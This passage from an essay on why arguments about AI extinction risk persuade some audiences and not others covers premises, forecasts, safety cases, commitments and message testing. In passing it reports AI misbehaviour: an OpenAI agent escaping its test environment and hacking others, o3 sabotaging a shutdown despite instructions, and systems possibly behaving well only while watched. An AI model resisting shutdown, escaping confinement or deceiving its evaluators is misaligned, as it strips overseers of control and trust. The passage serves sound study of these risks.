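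The pattern repeated on 30 November. Amodei published a legislative plan that included mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the laboratories, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next. He also wanted the government to be able to block training or release. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI could exceed human intelligence, which companies could pass only after proving their safeguards. They warned that even a perfectly aligned system might be uncontrollable if it far exceeded human understanding. This claim goes further than P3, which is about systems with the wrong objectives.

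Sacks called Amodei's plan obvious "regulatory capture". He wrote that large laboratories could absorb the fixed costs, but that the plan would not work for the many small custom models businesses were adopting. VandeHei and Allen answered that safety advocates had long worried about small models too, especially those that anyone can download and strip of their guardrails. Congress had passed no new law when they wrote on 2 December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

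## Missing premises or something else: comparing the explanations

Before deciding what to say to an audience, a speaker has to know why the argument failed with it. In 2023 Richard Blumenthal took a warning about the survival of humanity to be about jobs. Explaining why an AI system would resist shutdown might have helped him. The same explanation would not address the objections of David Sacks, which concern the rules that AI companies want and who would profit from them.

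It is tempting to blame a missing premise every time, because anyone can always find one. Fogelin (2005), in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, an essay he first published in 1985, showed how. Take any argument from r and s to t, add the premise "if r and s, then t", and the argument becomes valid. The philosopher Robert Fogelin called this "mere hand waving", since the new premise only restates the step people had doubted. "They lacked a premise" is therefore a real explanation only if it predicts what people will do once they have the premise. Its rivals make predictions too:

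- **A premise went unsaid.** People who hear it, with the reasons for it, should move towards the conclusion.
- **People heard the premise and rejected it.** They should be able to state it fairly and argue against it, and explaining it again should change little.
- **The burden of proof differs.** People should ask for evidence that the speaker thinks unnecessary, and should move when it arrives even if nobody has improved the argument.
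- **People distrust the speaker.** The same words should do better coming from someone with nothing to gain.
- **Interests or group identity decide.** Opinions should follow income, party or colleagues, and well-informed people should be no closer to agreement than anyone else.

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same audience or person. The grades below are rough judgements of the evidence for each. "Strong" means that a study tested the explanation or that many people gave that reason themselves. "Moderate" means a partial test or a few clear statements, and "weak" means the explanation is plausible but has little direct evidence.

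| Audience | Premise unsaid | Premise rejected | Burden of proof | Distrust of the speaker | Interests or identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning researchers | Moderate: many did not know the ideas, and half reported a lasting effect from an interview | Strong: they gave engineering reasons against P3 and P4 | Moderate: they asked for experiments | Weak: they preferred to hear from AI researchers | Weak: they have a career motive, but little shows that it decides |
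| Philosophers | Weak: the critics already knew the premises | Strong: they published detailed objections | Moderate: Thorstad asks for extraordinary evidence | Very little | Very little: several critics worked close to AI safety |
| AI ethics researchers | Weak: explaining P3 would not answer the charge of distraction | Moderate: prominent critics reject P1 | Weak: they too put the burden on developers | Strong: they suspect the companies and their money | Weak: they compete with AI safety for attention and funds |
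| Sceptical forecasters | Weak: they could state the case well and barely moved | Strong: they expected slower change and less dangerous goals | Strong: the two sides disputed which claim was extraordinary | Moderate: they gave little weight to the other side's experts | Weak: they have a method to defend |
| British parliamentarians | Moderate: many had assumed that engineers program an AI system's behaviour | Weak: a few peers doubted that general AI was near | Weak: ministers cited continuing debate about superintelligence | Moderate: some suspected executives of hype | Weak: ministers often met the industry, which does not show influence |
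| American lawmakers | Moderate: Blumenthal thought of jobs, and Scott did not share P2 | Weak: few argued against P3 to P5 | Strong: Newsom wanted empirical analysis, and an escaped agent moved Congress | Strong: Trump, Cruz and Scott questioned why companies wanted rules | Moderate: members faced an election, but many crossed party lines |

Missing premises best explain why the arguments falter among legislators and some machine learning researchers, who had heard the least about AI risk. Even there the evidence is weak, because it comes from people's own reports and a campaigner's account of her meetings. Field's reading experiment and the forecasters' debates were better tests because they measured beliefs before and after, and both found little change. Neither is conclusive, since Field's readers had only a short text and the sceptical forecasters were selected for their scepticism.

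Some apparent refusals don't belong anywhere in the table. Lord Markham, for example, accepted the danger but opposed a moratorium. A campaigner who counted only support for a moratorium would wrongly record him as unpersuaded by the AI risk argument.

Unstated premises are also common. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, and found that 76 percent depended on at least one premise the speaker had not stated. The conclusions included optimistic ones, so leaving premises unstated can't by itself explain why one side's argument falters.

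Which premises people leave out matters more. The podcast's guests stated 95 percent of their forecasts, but left out about a third of their claims about causes and about two-fifths of their definitions and value judgements. On existential risk, Koçak and colleagues found that opponents differed mainly over forecasts and causes. They compared Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who thinks the dangers are manageable, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control is impossible. Both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. LeCun expects people to develop countermeasures as AI improves, such as a personal assistant that blocks manipulative messages like a spam filter. Yampolskiy replies that extinction would leave no second chance.

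So people who disagree about forecasts are mostly rejecting something they have heard, while a missing premise could still explain disagreements about causes. However, the language models had to infer what speakers left out by assuming that the speakers were coherent, and podcast guests are more used to defending their views than most people.

### When knowing more does not help

Field found that the least concerned respondents knew the least about AI safety, and concluded that communication should begin by establishing clear concepts. Science communication researchers would recognise this as the deficit model, the idea that people reject what scientists tell them because they know too little.

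The deficit model has a poor reputation, partly because decades of surveys gave it little support. Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*, pooled 193 surveys from 40 countries because earlier results on knowledge and attitudes were "at best diverse and at worst contradictory". But Besley and Yeo, in *The Evidence Against the Deficit Model*, argue that people have drawn too broad a lesson from the evidence, which shows only that textbook knowledge is weakly related to favourable attitudes to science. Telling people about risks and benefits, what others think and do, or whom they can trust often changes beliefs, even when the communication is one-way. Sturgis and Allum (2004), in *Science in Society*, also found that knowledge clearly mattered to attitudes, though in a more complicated way than the model assumes.

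Knowing the definition of "instrumental convergence" is close to textbook knowledge. Learning that nobody writes an AI system's behaviour line by line is more useful, because it removes a specific reason for thinking the danger absurd. The deficit model therefore fits García Martínez's parliamentarians fairly well, but not the forecasters, since weeks of study barely moved the sceptics.

Field's survey also found that the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning concepts than the rest. By the same reasoning, a sceptic could recommend teaching them more machine learning to reduce their concern.

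### Group loyalty

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, has spent years testing a rival to the deficit model that he calls cultural cognition, the idea that people tend to form beliefs about risk that fit the groups they belong to. *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) tested both ideas on climate change with a survey of about 1,500 American adults. If ignorance caused the public's indifference, the people who were best at science and numbers should have been the most worried. Instead, they were the most divided along cultural lines.

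Kahan and colleagues explain this by the personal consequences of holding a belief. One voter's opinion has almost no effect on the climate, but the voter can lose friends over it. People therefore have a personal reason to agree with those close to them, and those who reason well are better at finding arguments for the views they share.

Congress in 2026 did not fit this pattern neatly. Members of both parties worked together on bills and letters, and many Republicans declined to call the danger a hoax. That may not last. Most of the members who called for urgent action in September were Democrats, and once a president has called something a hoax, agreeing or disagreeing becomes a way of showing loyalty. If AI risk becomes a party issue, Kahan's theory predicts that better briefings will push informed members further apart.

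The philosophers are a clearer exception, because Thorstad and Sharadin published objections while working at institutions close to AI safety, where agreeing would have been easier. The forecasters look more like Kahan's subjects, because each side expected to learn most if people like themselves changed their minds. But people who trust a group's judgement follow it in much the same way as people who are afraid to leave the group, and the debates gave no way to distinguish the two.

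Machine learning researchers have a personal reason to dismiss the argument too, because accepting that AI may cause a catastrophe means considering whether their own work is harmful. This must affect some people, but 1,171 employees of AI companies still signed a warning about the technology they were building.

People may also resist evidence because of the policy that comes with it. *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, a paper by Kahan's group, reports an experiment in which everyone received the same scientific information about climate change. Some participants also learned that geoengineering, deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate, could supplement limits on emissions. Those who did were less divided over whether the climate science was valid. The warnings about AI that Sacks hears usually come with proposals for audits and licences. It would be useful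 to know how he and other opponents of regulation would judge the same evidence if it came with a remedy they liked.

### Disagreements that argument may not reach

Fogelin thought ordinary argument needs shared beliefs and a shared way of settling disputes. Two baseball fans who disagree about who hit more triples last year can look it up, because both accept the record book. He also described a bleaker possibility, which he called deep disagreement, where the parties' underlying principles conflict. They can then agree on the facts, reason carefully and still reach different conclusions.

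Fogelin doubted that people could settle a deep disagreement by stating their underlying principles and arguing about those. He argued that a claim such as "the fetus is a person" is backed by a whole system of beliefs and ways of living that support one another. Davson-Galle (1992), in *Arguing, Arguments, and Deep Disagreements*, agreed that some disagreements cannot be resolved rationally, but thought that a single proposition could be enough to cause one. On either view, stating every premise of the AI risk argument might show people exactly where they differ without resolving the disagreement.

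The dispute between AI safety and AI ethics over whose harm is urgent may be of this kind. It resembles Fogelin's example of affirmative action, where one side assumes that only individuals can have moral claims and the other assumes that groups can too. No new fact about AI will show whether a person injured today has a stronger claim than someone who might die in ten years. The forecasters had a similar difficulty, since they could not look up which historical precedent was relevant.

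But much of the dispute over AI risk responds to facts, which a deep disagreement should not do. An escaped agent changed what Blumenthal and Hawley were willing to say. The median sceptical forecaster named a test result that would make them much more worried. Fogelin himself warned that deep disagreements need not be common and that heated arguments are not necessarily deep.

Henderson (2020), in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, distinguishes two readings of him, one in which certain principles by their nature make rational argument impossible and another in which the parties merely lack common ground. The forecasters fit the second reading better, since they built some common ground, though not enough to close much of the gap between them.

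### Krueger's rules of thumb

Most of the explanations so far find fault with the audience, but the simplest alternative is that the audience is right. Nobody has time to study every prediction of disaster, so people use quick rules to decide which to take seriously, and these rules usually work. Krueger's *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails* lists eight that count against the AI risk argument, though events have since weakened some of them.

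| Rule of thumb | How it stands in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Only outsiders are worried | Out of date: many leading AI researchers have issued warnings |
| People who predict that technology will ruin the world have a poor record | Still applies |
| Nobody can explain how it would happen | Partly answered: P3 and P4 have detailed accounts, P5 much less so |
| It comes from science fiction | Misleading: Turing gave a version of the warning in 1951 |
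| Nobody can test it | Partly answered: experiments test some ingredients, but not the catastrophe |
| It is too extreme | Still applies |
| The AI systems I train are stupid | Out of date |
| It is too far off to plan for | Much weaker: forecasters now expect AGI sooner |

David Krueger, an AI safety researcher who thinks the danger is real, once doubted P1 himself. In *Facing ai extinction*, Krueger (2023) recalls that before 2012 he did not expect human-level AI in his lifetime. The article opens with the White House press secretary failing to suppress her laughter when a reporter asked whether it was crazy to worry that everyone on Earth would die. She could find the question funny without examining P1 to P6, because it broke the rule about extreme claims.

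Krueger wrote the list from the point of view of someone who had barely encountered the argument, and a senior safety researcher complained that some entries were straw men that mocked the sceptics. Another commenter took the rule about testing more seriously and separated two ideas in it. The first is that good research needs quick feedback, which a one-off catastrophe cannot provide, and this had kept the commenter out of AI safety for years. The second is that people should trust only what somebody has already verified, but that rule is useless for warnings they must act on before the event.

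The philosopher John Danaher (2015) raises a related worry in *Why AI doomsayers are like sceptical theists and why it matters*, which compares Bostrom's defence of AI risk with a defence of belief in God. Sceptical theists answer the problem of evil by holding that people can't judge God's reasons. Similarly, if a superintelligence might behave well only to hide its intentions, people can't treat its good behaviour as evidence that it is safe. An outsider has some reason to be wary of an argument with this structure, even though a deceptive machine is possible.

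These rules are good enough for a busy person deciding what to read, but they are a poor basis for complete confidence. If only one in a hundred predictions that break them came true, a prediction of extinction would still have a 1 percent chance of coming true, which one of the sceptical forecasters called a high risk.

*Formalizing the “AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous” argument* gives the sceptic a better version. In it, Alice has a good technical theory of why AI is dangerous, and Bob points to humanity's long record of progress. Bob cannot find a flaw in her theory, but he knows that good theories often turn out wrong, so he is entitled to lower his estimate of the risk. How far he should lower it depends on whether the past is a good guide to a world with machines more capable than people, since that record contains no such machines.

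### Who looks for the arguments

The forecaster Nuño Sempere thought the stock of arguments was biased. A small, intelligent community had spent years finding reasons to worry about AI, and no comparable community had put the same effort into finding reasons not to, because people who think the idea is nonsense usually work on something else. A fair-minded reader who weighs the available arguments will then find the case for danger stronger than it is. Colleagues in his forecasting group compared this with Christian apologetics and Marxism, whose defenders have an answer to every common objection and sincerely feel that they are winning. Sempere himself put the chance of catastrophe at around 10 percent, and he was arguing against people who put it at 80.

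*But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes Philip Trammell's description of how such a bias could arise without anyone being dishonest. Suppose 100 people hear an argument with six steps, and at each step a fifth of those still listening are unconvinced and leave. Twenty-six reach the end, and all of them believe the conclusion. Each of the other 74 left over a step that four-fifths of its hearers accepted. The believers can truthfully report that everyone who heard the whole argument agrees with it, and that most people find any particular sceptic's objection weak. Yet about three-quarters of the original audience rejected the argument, and the believers would have the same experience whether or not it was sound.

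A MIRI employee answered Sempere that the incentives had often worked against pessimism. MIRI began as an attempt to build AGI as fast as possible, and it lost its first big donor, Peter Thiel, after he decided that it had become too gloomy. Machine learning researchers far outnumber the people who worry about extinction and have good reason to look for proof that their work is safe. This is a good answer to the charge that people became pessimists for money, but Sempere's point about effort doesn't depend on it. The same employee conceded that sceptics had put in shallower effort, more like winning an argument at the water cooler than working on the question full time.

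One reader of Noosphere89's post had come to accept AI risk over four years, partly by reading the critics and finding that they kept missing the main points. That is some evidence for the argument, but Trammell's model also predicts weak critics, because the able ones may have left at the first step. Philosophers such as Thorstad and Gallow have since produced more of the sustained criticism that Sempere found lacking. They found real gaps in older versions of the argument, which suggests that Sempere was right to suspect unnoticed ones.

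A direct test would present the full argument to randomly chosen people. Gates came close to choosing people at random, and the forecasters' debate came close to presenting the full argument, but neither study did both.

### Agreement needs explaining too

Trammell's model explains why people accept the arguments as much as why they reject them. In an early 2021 survey, 91 percent of researchers on long-term AI topics at places such as MIRI, OpenAI and DeepMind gave at least a 10 percent chance that the future would be drastically worse because AI systems failed to do what their operators wanted. A year later, 48 percent of machine learning conference authors gave a similar chance of an extremely bad outcome. The surveys used different questions, but they also sampled different groups. A commenter on Bensinger's essay, *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, compared the 91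 percent to the share of philosophers of religion who believe in God. Most specialists in that field are theists, but this is weak evidence about philosophers in general, because believers are more likely to choose the subject.

Sempere also noticed that people who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the AI safety community lives, often became more worried, and he suspected social pressure. His critic at MIRI thought that people need time and company to think through an idea this strange properly. Newcomers would become more worried under either explanation, so the change doesn't favor one over the other.

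Legislators also take shortcuts. Baroness Cass was worried because AI executives were, and some British politicians signed ControlAI's statement without a briefing. They may be right to worry, but a legislator who relies on Geoffrey Hinton's name has no reply to a colleague who cites his fellow Turing Award winner Yann LeCun. Members of Congress who became alarmed after the Hugging Face hack had better evidence, at least about what AI systems can do.

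Even well-informed believers rely on one another's judgment. The concerned forecasters expected to become much less worried if a few alignment researchers they trusted did. A sceptic could ask how much of their original concern came from P1 to P6 and how much from knowing who else believed those premises.

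## Ways to make the argument carry its premises

A speaker can restructure the AI risk argument so that anyone who accepts the conclusion also receives the reasons for it. Numbered premises and safety cases do this by stating the reasons explicitly. A speaker can also look for actions that people will take together despite disagreeing about the reasons. Conditional commitments and what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls "incompletely theorized agreements" both work this way.

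### Numbered premises with probabilities

Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of roughly 5 percent was the product of these probabilities, one for each premise from P1 to P6:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

A sceptic might accept four of these figures but expect designers to find safe objectives without much trouble, and so lower P3 from 40 to 10 percent. The sceptic might also expect people to regain control after an expensive failure, and so lower P5 from 40 to 20 percent. Together these changes divide the result by eight, to 0.64 percent.

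Real sceptics have done the same exercise. In May 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment collected superforecasters' estimates for Carlsmith's premises.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Imaginary sceptic | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1: APS systems become feasible by 2070 | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| P2: strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| P3: safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 10% | 58% |
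| P4: some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 65% | 25% |
| P5: this disempowers humanity | 40% | 20% | 5% |
| P6: that is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.64% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters found P1 to P3 more likely than Carlsmith did, and P4 to P6 much less likely. Explaining to them why alignment is difficult would have wasted time. They needed a reason to believe people would fail to contain a system that had already done serious damage, and nobody could have guessed that from their overall estimate.

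Other reviewers' estimates for the report's argument ranged from 0.00002 percent, the product of David Thorstad's figures, to more than 77 percent, from Nate Soares of MIRI. Thorstad's lowest figure was 0.1 percent for P3, so a conversation with him should probably start there. Finding the disputed premise doesn't settle the dispute, though. Carlsmith, for example, read the superforecasters' reasons and moved only somewhat towards their view.

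Multiplying the probabilities of many premises may also make the total too low, for three reasons Carlsmith gives. People may estimate a later premise without really imagining that the earlier ones have come true. They may also be reluctant to call any premise nearly certain, so each extra premise lowers the total. A reader who never goes above 90 percent for any premise cannot put a six-step argument above 53 percent, or a twelve-step version of the same argument above 28 percent. Finally, a catastrophe could happen even if one premise were false. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives in P2.

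The reviews contain some signs of this bias. The superforecasters' figures multiply to 0.2 percent, but their overall estimate was 1 percent. That gap is hard to interpret because figures that combine many people's answers need not multiply exactly. Daniel Kokotajlo's answers are clearer because they come from one person. His six figures multiply to about 44 percent, but his overall estimate was 65 percent, though he had raised the objection himself.

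Carlsmith checked his estimate by compressing the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent. These also multiply to about 5 percent, but he thought the check was weak because he was used to thinking in six steps. Using fewer premises can also hide steps that are all necessary. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 percent. The method is therefore better for finding where two people disagree than for measuring the risk. It also takes patience, and the machine learning researchers in the reading test rated Carlsmith's talk last.

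### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, railways and military aircraft. They start with one broad claim and break it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly. They also write down the context and assumptions. A small case for an imaginary AI agent that writes software might look like this:

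- Main claim: operators can stop the agent within one minute at any time.
- Context: the agent runs on one company's servers and cannot reach the files that contain its own network.
- Supporting claim: the off switch works whatever the agent does. Evidence: engineers used it 500 times while a copy of the agent, under orders to stay running, tried to prevent them.
- Supporting claim: the agent has not copied itself elsewhere. Evidence: records of all the data leaving the servers.
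- Assumption: the copy tried as hard in the tests as the agent ever would in use.

The developer has to make this argument, and a critic looks for its weakest point, which here is the assumption. Ngo and colleagues feared that a capable system might behave well only while it knew it was in training. In a safety case, the developer has to address that concern to defend the assumption. People can ask for a safety case without accepting P1 to P6, and a sceptic who thinks the agent is harmless should expect one to be easy to write.

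*Safety Cases* (Clymer and colleagues, 2024) considers how these arguments would have to change as AI improves. At first, a developer can argue that a system isn't capable of causing a catastrophe. Once that is no longer true, the developer must show either that outside controls would hold even if the system tried to defeat them, or that the system deserves trust. Trustworthiness is the hardest of the three to support with tests, for the reason Ngo and colleagues gave.

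The main drawback is that a safety case can look thorough and still be wrong. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. Writing a safety case did not expose this unstated premise. A developer who is sure that its AI system is harmless could make the same mistake, so somebody who doubts the conclusion needs to read the case.

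### Conditional commitments

People who disagree about whether something will happen can still agree on what to do if it does. A conditional commitment is a promise to take a particular action if people observe a particular thing. The parties have to choose the observation, the action, a deadline and somebody to judge whether the observation has occurred. For example, a developer might promise that if independent testers find that a model can copy itself to outside computers and evade removal, the developer will withhold the model until the testers confirm that new safeguards prevent this.

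Such a promise should cost a sceptic little. In the forecasters' debate, the median sceptic gave a 1 percent chance that testers would report abilities like these by the end of 2030. If keeping the promise would cost $1 billion, that sceptic should expect to lose $10 million, while someone who puts the chance at 30 percent should expect to lose $300 million. A sceptic who still refuses may be less confident than they sound, or they may distrust the testers or think the action too drastic.

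A worried person makes a different concession, accepting that development can continue until the testers find evidence of danger. This is a bad bargain if the first clear evidence would come too late, or if a system could hide its abilities during tests.

Anthropic has had to apply a commitment of this kind, a promise of stricter safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with those safeguards, explaining that it had not established that the model needed them but could no longer rule it out. A less cautious company could have looked at the same test results and decided that the promise didn't apply. A company can also rewrite its own policy, which is a reason to define in law both the trigger and who decides whether it has been met.

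### One conclusion, different reasons

Courts often have to decide cases without settling the philosophy behind them. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, observed that the people in a legal dispute can agree on a result, and on fairly narrow reasons for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. For example, two judges may both allow a protest march, although one cares most about individual liberty and the other about healthy elections. When people can't agree on an abstraction, they move to something more particular. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, described the reverse, in which people agree on an abstraction such as freedom of speech but not on what it requires. Agreeing on the abstraction helps them write a constitution but doesn't settle particular cases.

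Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to the divide between people concerned with AI's present harms and those concerned with more advanced systems. They proposed that the two communities set a disagreement aside when they are unlikely to resolve it soon and a practical problem is urgent. For example, both might support limits on AI-generated disinformation, the first to protect today's elections and the second because a misinformed society would cope badly with later dangers. Stix and Maas drew encouragement from the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s, who largely agreed on concrete policies and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting those systems.

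Stix and Maas also warned that an agreement that skips the reasons may break down when circumstances change, and that nobody can say in advance where. They added that it may cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. They thought the worst outcome was agreement on a vague principle, because people would not have examined their differences or changed anything in practice.

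The best-known attempt at such an agreement about superintelligence is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched on 22 October 2025. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to end only once scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, among the first signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories soon afterwards.

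*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) collects some of their reasons. The computer scientist Stuart Russell regards the Statement as a demand for adequate safety measures on a technology that its own developers think could cause extinction. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore calls superintelligent machines immoral and unnecessary as well as dangerous. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt objects to AI that grooms children and makes "zillions of dollars serving ads", a reason that doesn't depend on P3, P4 or P5.

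In Sunstein's terms, the Statement is closer to a clause of a constitution than to a court's decision, because it leaves open who would enforce the prohibition and how anyone would measure consensus. The AI policy writer Dean Ball objected to this, and thought that any workable version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign", as thezvi recounts in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that people had rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour were far easier to implement.

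Ball also wrote that he would have stayed silent if the Statement had simply opposed superintelligence for ever. He disliked the condition about safety because he didn't see how existing research could proceed under it. This surprised Kokotajlo, who had imagined that the drafters included the condition to make the Statement more appealing to people like Ball. A premise added to appeal to one reader can put off another, and it is hard to know how readers will react without asking them.

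The more specific conclusion also lost some prominent signatories. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis had all signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 sentence about extinction, which commits nobody to a policy. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* reports that its writer offered the 2025 Statement to the heads of all the leading US AI companies and that none signed.

*This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) describes a later, more detailed agreement, a declaration of 33 principles that labour unions, churches, conservative commentators and progressive groups endorsed in March 2026. Some are specific enough to become law, such as compulsory labels on bots and criminal liability for executives responsible for certain egregious harms. People can agree on these for very different reasons, as Sunstein would expect. But labelling a chatbot does nothing to stop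 a more capable system from seeking power, so the measures that are easiest to agree on may not be the ones needed if the AI risk argument is right.

### One claim for three readers

In the claim that "an advanced AI system may resist being shut down," "advanced" has no fixed meaning, "may" could mean one chance in a million or one in two, and "resist" suggests a machine with a will. Each reader needs different words and a different kind of support for the claim.

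A machine learning reviewer wants a result that another laboratory could check. For that reader, the argument might become:

1. Researchers gave AI agents a task and told them that their computer would shut down before they finished it.
2. The instructions stated clearly that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing.
3. Some agents disabled the shutdown anyway, more often than accidents would explain.
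4. Therefore training can produce agents that sometimes prevent a shutdown in this setting.

Experiments have to support the first three lines. In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a shutdown in 7 of 100 runs despite an instruction to allow it. Omitting the second line would leave out the premise that this reader is most likely to question. Researchers at Google DeepMind argued that the model had faced conflicting instructions, and found in their own tests that models complied once the prompt gave the shutdown clear priority. Even if all three lines hold, the conclusion covers only the agents in the experiment and includes no claim about their motives.

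A philosopher will accept imaginary cases but wants to see every condition:

1. The system has a goal that concerns what happens after the time of the shutdown.
2. It believes that the shutdown would make the goal less likely to come about.
3. It knows of an act that would prevent the shutdown and would serve the goal better, all things considered.
4. It has no other goal or rule, such as deferring to its operators, that outweighs this.
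5. It does whatever it believes will best serve its goals and rules.
6. Therefore it will try to prevent the shutdown.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the argument does not use the word "intelligence", which Müller and Cannon found to have two meanings. The third line answers Gallow's point that something can be useful to an agent without being worth pursuing. The fifth describes what it is to be a consistent agent, and a philosopher can grant it as a definition. The argument gives no support for the first four lines, so the speaker has shown only that a system that met these conditions would try to prevent its shutdown. A reader who gave each of those four lines a 50 percent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were true, would put the probability that all four are true at about 6 percent.

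A legislator has to decide what to require of whom:

1. "AI system" here means software that can carry out long tasks on computers by itself, which a chatbot that only answers questions cannot do.
2. Developers train these systems and cannot read their future behaviour from the code.
3. At least one such system has already got out of the environment its developer had confined it to.
4. No developer has shown that it could stop its most capable system in every situation.
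5. Whoever sells a product that could do serious damage should have to show that they can stop it.
6. Therefore developers should have to demonstrate this before release.

The definition comes first because people in AI policy mean radically different things by "artificial intelligence", as the Foundation for American Innovation's *How I Approach AI Policy* (2025) points out. Some have in mind systems that could soon do all human intellectual work, while others think that impossible. The agent that escaped from OpenAI's test in July 2026 supports the third line, and a legislator can have investigators check the escape without trusting a company. But the speaker should not describe the escape as resisting shutdown, which is different. The fourth line would need hearings or audits, because outsiders cannot see all of a company's tests. The fifth is a value judgement, the same one behind comparisons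 with aircraft and medicines. In a poll that Hardin cites, 83 percent of Americans agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI, which suggests that many voters share a similar judgement.

| Reader | Conclusion that the premises support | Question left open |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning reviewer | Some agents disable a shutdown in one kind of test | What more capable systems will do |
| Philosopher | A system that met five conditions would try to prevent its shutdown | Whether anyone will build one |
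| Legislator | Developers should have to show that they can stop their systems | How likely resistance is |

All three conclusions are weaker than the original sentence sounds, and much weaker than P5. But they can support one another. If agents still disabled the shutdown in experiments with clear instructions, that result would be evidence for the philosopher's fourth line and would give a legislator a stronger reason to demand a demonstration.

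### Tests of moral reframing and AI messages

Speakers can also argue from the audience's moral values instead of their own, which the psychologist Matthew Feinberg and the sociologist Robb Willer call moral reframing. In a 2013 study, they found that American conservatives supported environmental protection about as much as liberals did after reading a message about pollution contaminating something pure. A message about harm to nature left the usual gap between the two groups. In 2015 they reported that conservatives responded better to an argument for same-sex marriage that stressed the couples' patriotism than to one about fairness, and that liberals responded better to military spending when the argument was about reducing inequality. People rarely reframe arguments this way unprompted. When Feinberg and Willer asked liberals to persuade conservatives, fewer than one in ten appealed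 to values conservatives hold more strongly.

A speaker might therefore talk about family and human dignity to conservatives, and about concentrated corporate power to liberals. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) suggests that separate versions may be unnecessary. In July and August 2026, the research firm played messages about AI risk to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, and found one sequence that worked with all of them. It starts with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moves on to the OpenAI agent that escaped and hacked others, and then turns to future catastrophes. This resembles Yudkowsky's advice to begin with what the audience already accepts. But focus groups are small, and people can like a message without learning any of P1 to P6 from it.

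The most detailed comparison of themes comes from Trippenbach and colleagues, who surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote three short messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents picked the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also did well. Existential risk scored lowest overall but came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

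The survey forced people to choose between messages, so it ranks them without showing whether any of them changed people's minds. Respondents also saw only a sentence or two at a time, which is too short to supply a missing premise. Trippenbach and colleagues work for campaigning and policy organisations. Their advice is complicated by their own focus groups, where people cared a great deal about the danger to jobs but rarely connected it with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

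Tests that ask about the danger itself have given mixed results. In *Effective AI Outreach*, 79 percent of participants said they had become more concerned after reading about catastrophic risks for an average of three minutes. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a rougher poll of the American public, in which estimates of the risk rose by only about 1.3 percent on average after people read an argument for it. When the poll added counterarguments, more people lowered their estimate than raised it. AI Impacts called its results very confusing, but the two studies together suggest that people who say they are more concerned may hardly have changed their estimate of the risk, and that an argument looks stronger than it is when tested without counterarguments.

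A longer event had a larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a survey of 89 people before and after they attended a talk and a two-sided conversation at Harvard. Their median estimate of existential risk, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 percent. People who knew less about the subject beforehand moved more, as one would expect if they had lacked some of the premises. But these people had chosen to attend, and half of them already put the risk at 50 percent or more, so they were unlike Field's machine learning researchers or the sceptical forecasters.

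More tailoring does not always help. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), a preregistered experiment on climate change, American parents read AI-written letters presented as coming from the future. A letter from their own child worked no better than one from a stranger. Campaigners can't rely on instinct either, since research cited in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found that political practitioners are poor at predicting which messages will persuade the public.

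### Dilution and contradiction

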